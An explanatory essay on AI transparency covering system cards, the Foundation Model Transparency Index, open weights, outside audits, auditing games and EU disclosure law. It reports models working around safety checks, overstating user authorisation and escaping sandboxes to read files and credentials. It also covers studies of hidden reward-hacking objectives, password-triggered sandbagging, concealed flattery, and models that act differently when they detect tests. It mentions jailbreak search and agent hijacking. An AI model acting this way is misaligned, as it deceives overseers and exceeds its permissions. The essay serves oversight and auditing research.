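The model is five times as likely to misjudge an older woman as a younger one, but a bank that checked only sex and age separately would miss this, because the error rate is 6% for women, for men and for each age group. A developer could still hide a problem by choosing convenient groups. That may be why Mitchell's team also wanted developers to explain their choice, as *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes.

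### From two pages to two hundred

Language models have many more uses than a single-purpose system such as a smile detector, and developers of the most capable ones now publish much longer documents, called system cards. Safety testing has become the main subject of these documents, and OpenAI introduces its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report on its safety work. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a 2025 commentary, says the cards were meant to work like nutrition labels, with details of the architecture and training data, and blames competition for the move away from that purpose. Companies also differ in how much they report. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card "a light read" because it lacks much of what Anthropic includes.

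Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Both models have the same weights. Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to the public, while Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos.

The card's account of the training data and process takes up less than a page. Anthropic writes that it used a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It names its web crawler and gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. But it doesn't name the datasets or give their size, and this part of the card doesn't give the number of weights or the computing power used in training. A bank couldn't tell from this account whether the private datasets included other lenders' files. *Behold Mythos!* had listed Fable 5's number of weights, architecture,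 training data and methods as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz writes that the training section didn't change meaningfully in the next release.

Anthropic is much more forthcoming about what its tests found, including unfavourable results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also more willing to assert things it knew to be false when a company instructed it to. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

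An outsider could check some of the statements in the card but not others.

| Statement in the card | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| The web crawler respects site owners' instructions | Site owners, by comparing their server logs with the instructions |
| The model's knowledge ends in June 2026 | Any user, roughly, by asking about events before and after that date |
| Scores on public tests | Researchers with enough money to rerun the tests and enough detail about the settings |
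| Fable and Mythos share identical weights | Only someone with access to the weights |
| Workarounds and similar incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Only someone with access to Anthropic's internal records |
| The risk of catastrophic harm is low | Nobody can measure it directly, but outsiders can dispute the reasoning |

Even the checkable statements can only be checked in part. Server logs can show how the crawler behaved, but not whether Anthropic bought a copy of the site from someone else. Some of the most reassuring numbers are also the hardest to check. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic built the scenarios and ran the test, so nobody else can repeat it to confirm the apparent improvement unless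 the company shares them.

When a developer publishes its evidence, critics can at least dispute its judgement on specific grounds instead of only saying that they don't trust it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, and in the card for Mythos 5.2 the company judged that using the model internally did not double its rate of progress. Mowshowitz objected that the central estimate was 1.88 times the normal rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so nobody could confidently rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected of future models.

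### Mistakes, emphasis and omissions

Developers write system cards themselves, often in a hurry, and some of the mistakes are small. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that was actually from Claude Opus 4.6 and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company fixed several charts labeled with the wrong model's name.

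Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training and expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone who read the card before then got a less cautious version. Public change logs are good practice, but they can only list errors that somebody noticed.

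An accurate card can also give the wrong impression. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes researchers' complaint that Anthropic reported declines in safety, including in the model's handling of self-harm risks, "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They also noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, usually meaning data that contain the test questions. They found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regard the problem as common to the leading developers.

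However, disclosure can change what a company does. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it announced that it would limit the model's help with some AI research without telling users when this happened. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Without the announcement, few users could have discovered such a rare intervention. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and later added that Anthropic had withdrawn the policy after widespread outrage among researchers (Willison, 2026).

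Most models come from much smaller developers, who have less to fear from critics but may still want users. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. That gives developers some reason to write them, although a download doesn't show that anybody read the card or that the card was accurate.

### Scoring companies on 100 questions

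The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what big developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems after release.

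Seven of the companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers then marked each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could reply with corrections or new disclosures, and their replies raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into taking part.

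| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest scores in 2025, at 14 each. The December 2025 edition is the latest. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a separate annual report, includes the same fall in the average score (Help Net Security, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, 2026), but is not a new round of scoring.

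The 17-point fall, from 58 to 41, probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. The researchers rewrote the test for 2025, so 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. They also made some indicators stricter. A developer could once earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Four of the companies were new to the index and scored badly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

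Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of the companies contacted for the 2024 edition submitted reports, but only 30% agreed to for the 2025 edition. One company that declined in 2025 said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

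Companies still disclosed least about their training data. They averaged 15% on five questions about matters such as the data's size and languages, and eight scored zero. Twelve companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs provided the code and prompts that other researchers would need to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Wan and colleagues also concluded that model cards and technical reports generally lack essential information about the model. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic facts such as size and architecture.

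People can easily miss information that developers have published. For the six companies that submitted no report, the researchers also had an AI agent search public sources. On average, the agent found information on 13 indicators per company that the human team had overlooked, and missed information on eight that the team had found. Some of what it retrieved only looked relevant, so people still had to check it. A loan officer at a small bank is unlikely to find information that specialists miss after weeks of searching.

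The index measures only whether companies disclose information. A company that reported paying its data workers badly could earn the same point as one that reported paying them well. Companies can also earn some points by saying they lack a piece of information, provided they name the supplier that has it. A chart of the company's teams earns as many points as an evaluation of the model's risks. Marking a disclosure as sufficient doesn't establish that it is true, since that would often require access to private records. A high score also doesn't mean that a model's computation is easier to follow, and this applies to IBM's Granite 3.3, a neural network that scored 95 points.

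### Why companies keep secrets, and whether they need to

Competition is the most obvious reason companies withhold information about their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies spending enormous sums on computing may see it as a competitive advantage and so conceal details about it. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

IBM's disclosures are one reply to the argument that competition justifies secrecy. IBM earned every point on what went into its model, and it published a cost estimate of $10 million for Granite 3 8B, including $4 million for processing data. A company can therefore disclose such things and stay in business, though a developer with a far more expensive model probably has more to lose. The argument from competition seems reasonable for the details of a new training method, but it is much weaker for the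 names of outside firms hired to assess risks, which Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba also failed to disclose.

Copyright gives companies a different reason to keep quiet about their data. A list of sources could become evidence in a copyright lawsuit, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) say that developers became more secretive partly to avoid liability. They argue that without the information, writers and publishers can't check whether companies respect their wishes, and privacy regulators can't judge whether a model learned from sensitive data. Fear of being sued explains the secrecy but is a poor justification for it, since the people who might sue could have a good case.

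Developers can produce useful summaries of their training data. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four of them a passing grade. The Swiss model Apertus got top marks throughout. In March 2026 they could find no summary from the leading developers, although European law requires one.

Security is sometimes a better reason for withholding information. Detailed instructions for getting around a safeguard could help an attacker, and a full set of test questions could end up in the next model's training data. But security doesn't justify refusing to discuss a subject at all. Eight of the 13 companies earned a point for describing how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think a company can give that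 much detail with little or no loss of protection.

Developers also publish more about abilities than about risks, probably because good test scores attract customers while an admitted danger could be used against the company in court. Customers can press developers to disclose more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing and other inputs, perhaps because a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of its risks. A large bank may therefore get answers that a member of the public would not, especially if it asks before signing a contract.

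### What open weights leave out

Wu Zhaohui's remedy at Bletchley Park was to release AI on open-source terms. In practice this usually means letting people download the weights, which reveals a good deal. Anyone with the files can see the architecture, count the weights, record the activations and run as many tests as they can afford. They can also keep using the same version after the developer has replaced it.

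A developer can release a model's weights without explaining how it made the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba both released the weights of their models in the 2025 index, but scored 32 and 26. Writer, an American company that kept its weights private, scored 72. Developers that released their weights scored higher on average, but much of their lead came from IBM and AI21 Labs.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, also has a definition of open-source AI, which asks for a description of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" this definition calls for. Developers rarely release training code either. IBM was the only company in the 2025 index to release code for both training and running its model. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024)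 includes a model card and a data card in an open release, and recommends that the data card explain how the developer collected and prepared the data. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code together, so fuller openness is possible, at least for a public project.

The missing training data matter even to someone who only wants to know how good a model is. Suppose a bank downloads a model that correctly answers 90% of the questions on a public test of financial knowledge. If half of those questions were in the training data and the model memorised them, it may have got all of that half right and only 80% of the rest. The bank can inspect every weight and still not know which questions were in the training data. It could write new questions, but with a list of the training data it could have checked whether it needed to.

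## Outside testing and audits

An auditor who could search the training data could tell the bank how many of the test questions were in it, and the developer wouldn't have to publish anything. Auditors could also settle some claims in system cards that the public has to take on trust, such as Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides an auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as the one about identical weights. Evaluation means measuring something about a model or a company, such as how often the model helps with dangerous requests. An audit then compares the result with a standard.

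AI audits have no settled standard. An accountant who audits a bank checks its books against detailed rules on what counts as income or debt, so two competent accountants should reach much the same result. In the United States, registered auditors must also follow the common standards of an oversight board, and the law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found no widely adopted norms for auditing AI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, still reported a lack of technical standards for testing the abilities of frontier models. Nobody has agreed how many harmful answers in a thousand should make a model fail. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety policy, but then the company is setting the standard for its own audit.

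Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor took on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because a company may alter a model or the software around it within days of an audit.

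### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues compared the kinds of access that a developer can give an auditor.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any prompt | Failures that the auditor's own prompts bring out | Failures that need an unusual prompt, and the causes of failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers as well, such as the probabilities of tokens | More failures, because the numbers guide the search | Most of what happens inside the model |
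| White-box | Weights, activations and permission to train the model further | Rare failures, hidden abilities, and information that the model represents | Mistakes in how the developer collected data or made decisions |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, records and internal test results, often with help from staff | Test questions or illegal material in the data, and careless decisions | What the model does with a particular prompt |

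Black-box access is often enough to show that a fault exists, such as a mortgage recommendation that depends on the applicant's name. It is much worse for ruling faults out, because there are too many possible prompts to try and some failures appear only with prompts that no person would think to type. With white-box access, auditors can compute which changes to a prompt would do most to produce a harmful answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from running such a search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one.

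An auditor who can train the model can also look for abilities the developer tried to remove. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a language model's safety measures almost entirely, so good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence that a dangerous ability is gone.

In principle, white-box access could even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said she was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to her views. This will seldom help in practice, because a capable model's activations will almost certainly encode what a user has just told it. Even if a classifier failed to find the information, it might be present in a form the classifier couldn't detect.

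*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on every kind of model and show how the system actually behaves, whereas an auditor can misread activations. These are good reasons to include black-box tests in every audit, but not to limit audits to them, because an auditor with access to the weights can run the same tests.

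Developers worry that auditors will leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run their own programs on a model but not copy it. Auditors can also work at the developer's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.

### What a perfect test result is worth

Suppose a model passes every test. If it fails on a share $p$ of all uses, the chance that $n$ independent tests reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

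$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. A model used ten million times a day could still fail 10,000 times a day at that rate. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the model would have to pass 30 million tests without a failure.

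The tests also have to be independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and rewords each a hundred times, the results may be little more informative than those of 30 tests, for which the limit is about 10%.

Even 30 million tests give no such limit if they don't represent real use. If testers leave out a kind of request that makes up 2% of real use, the model could get all 200,000 of those requests wrong every day without failing a test. Tests of language models normally have such gaps because nobody has a list of everything people will ask. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested. Attackers make the problem worse by searching for prompts that make the model fail.

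### Games with a hidden fault

Researchers can test auditors by hiding a fault in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. They trained a model to pursue an objective based on reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

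That score is encouraging, but every model the teams examined had a problem to find, so it doesn't show how often they would have raised a false alarm. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the auditors' task harder by including models that were not sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. A red team at Britain's AI Security Institute and two other organisations prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. To confuse the auditors, the red team also gave some of the five models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives.

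A blue team of three or four people then spent 160 working hours on the five models, reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. They would have got three right by declaring every model honest. The probes picked up signs of deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the odd habits, and the team didn't know which results to trust.

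For the next 80 hours, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Developers could therefore use a little extra training to remove any sandbagging before a test, even if they can't detect it. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that sandbag for their own reasons may be harder to correct than ones with a password. One blue team is also too few to give a reliable success rate.

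A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained each into models in two ways. They combined each way with two kinds of training against confessing, which produced 56 models for the agent to investigate. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It had ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

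| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that had the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that supplied the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering of the target's activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

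The three best tools were all black-box, although they need more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window provides. One hidden behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. When the helper had a model with this behaviour write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped identify it.

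Sparse autoencoders helped the agent discover one model's hostility to AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one, but with two of the black-box tools it succeeded in 15. Steering models towards honesty hurt the agent's performance because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

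This counts against the view that auditors need white-box access, though the experiment is a limited test of it. A better investigator might make better use of the internal evidence. In one case the autoencoder's features pointed directly to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't let the agent read the training data. Half of the chats used to train some of the models showed the hidden behaviour, so an auditor with access to them would probably have found it very quickly.

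### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that financial auditors don't expect when they inspect accounts. If it does, its test results don't represent its behaviour in ordinary use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were tests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models scored 0.76, and within each company's family the newest model did best. Part of the signal came from the style of the model that wrote the transcript rather than from the task, so the exact figures depend on which models' transcripts the researchers collect.

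*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted, and that the question itself may make the model suspicious. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at the model's activations instead, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

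A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that wrote about being tested also refused more requests and got better safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed the recognition inside the model and its compliance with harmful requests changed too. This suggests that the link isn't just a coincidence that arises because obviously harmful requests both look like tests and deserve refusal. Recognition can make a model seem safer than it is, if it behaves well because someone is watching, or less safe, if it behaves badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation is real. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based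 on tests can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the testers measured.

Inspecting a model's internals can help auditors partly correct for its recognition of tests. When Lindsey's team suppressed this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour appeared. The rate of misaligned behaviour measured this way may be closer to the true rate, but nobody knows how much recognition remained. This seems a stronger argument for white-box access than the scores in *AuditBench*, because an auditor who can only send prompts cannot make this correction.

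### Who audits frontier models in 2026

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models under voluntary agreements and have found problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

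Private groups have usually had less time and less freedom. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the longest unbroken access that one developer had given an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked under a nondisclosure agreement when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model, and it needed the company's approval to publish.

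The terms for outside assessors improved in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the other three assessors' terms.

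| Auditor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Offices, company hardware and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of a risk report, on biological and chemical weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
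| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Its own report, with redactions and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
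| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, and will set its own priorities within that run.

In its post, OpenAI promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, objecting that OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation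 has sued OpenAI, but Transluce's terms support the point about approval. Under its own terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Access is also of limited use to outside researchers who have little time. Those who investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

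Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are a further source of doubt. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like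 contract work.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their ties to the companies they examine and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies. For now, developers choose their auditors and negotiate the terms with each one, and laws requiring audits are only beginning to appear.

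None of these pilots covers what a bank does with a model after buying it. The bank could hire its own auditor to look for discrimination in its mortgage decisions. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model, and the bank has no power to order that second audit.

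## What the law requires developers to disclose and explain

The law may require a bank to tell an applicant why it refused her, even if the bank can't order an audit of the model it buys. Such duties are older than language models and usually fall on whoever made the decision. In the past few years, governments have also required developers to describe their systems and tests to regulators, business customers or the public. A developer can fully meet most of these newer requirements without being able to explain why its system produced a particular output.

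### A refused phone contract

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled a person who faces a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant the reasons for the particular decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the argument in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

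The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after an Austrian phone company refused a contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", yet the score it sent her showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her more information, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already received enough.

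CK went back to court, and an expert drew up a list of what she should receive. The list included her own data, the formula, the value the formula gave each item, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see other scores the formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

The EU Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is short and clear enough to understand. But a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result.

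This is very close to a counterfactual explanation. A refused mortgage applicant could learn how much lower her debt would have had to be for the lender to approve the loan. She would still know nothing about how the model works, but the ruling suggests that she may not need to know.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the judges found that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

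The ruling has two weak points. First, it doesn't guarantee that CK can check whether an explanation describes what was actually done. The judges said Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its account of her good credit didn't fit the refusal, but they didn't go as far as requiring that she be able to verify the explanation for herself, which the Vienna court had asked about. Second, the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The judges had closed part of this gap in an earlier case, SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, explains that a score itself counts as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The right may still not apply if a bank's loan officers really do weigh the score against other evidence.

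### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk and generally classifies those that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Several of its articles impose transparency duties.

| Article | Who must disclose | To whom | What | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer of a high-risk system | Businesses that use it | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, and help with interpreting outputs | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
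| 50 | Developers and users of certain systems | People who deal with the system or see its output | That they are dealing with AI, or that AI made the content | 2 August 2026, with a later date for some watermarks |
| 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model | EU and national authorities, companies that build on the model, and the public | Different documents for each | 2 August 2025 |
| 86 | Business that used a high-risk system to make a decision | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

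Only Article 86 requires anything like a reason for a single decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on her, if she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output, so a bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign the refusal. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement also makes no difference to whether a system is high-risk, according to *AI Act*, a lawyer's overview (Kowalski, 2026).

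A bank could probably satisfy Article 86, though, with a letter saying only that the system gave the applicant 52 points, that the bank requires 60, and that her debts were the main problem. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. A commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc is less hopeful about the right, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and partly because the GDPR still overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

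It isn't clear that people can use the Article 86 right yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement affects only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it began to apply on 2 August 2026. But according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the amended timetable also postpones the section of Chapter III that classifies systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that nobody can invoke a right about high-risk systems until the rules that define them apply. The argument seems weak given the right's purpose, since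 Annex III already lists the uses in question, but a court would have to decide.

The European Commission's *Article 13* comes closer to requiring explainable technology. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the businesses using them can interpret an output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" could require a detailed understanding of the system or very little. A loan officer might interpret a score of 52 well enough if she knew the pass mark and how often such scores turn out wrong. The developer can measure that error rate from outputs alone. Developers must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a developer whose system lacks this ability may have nothing to describe.

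Some developers may also argue that their product isn't high-risk. Kowalski notes that they can make this assessment themselves, for example if the system only does preparatory work for a human decision. A company that sells a language model for summarising mortgage applications would have an obvious interest in using that exception, even though a summary can easily determine the outcome. The Act doesn't allow the exception for systems that profile people, so many such products should still count as high-risk.

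### What makers of general-purpose models must hand over

Developers of models such as Claude or GPT have their own duties under Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53* sorts the information they must provide by audience. Authorities can ask for technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model. This must include the architecture, the number of weights, the main design choices and the reasons for them. Companies that build products on the model get enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training content, which Blankvoort and colleagues had looked for from the leading developers but not found.

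The "reasons" in that documentation are the developer's reasons for designing the model a certain way. An engineer can usually say why she chose a certain number of layers, but that doesn't help explain why the model recommended a refusal.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to comply. Its standard form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, shows who should receive each item of information. Under the form, developers supply information without waiting for a request to companies that build on their models. Authorities, however, must request it, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items they need. Developers who reject the code must show in some other way that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

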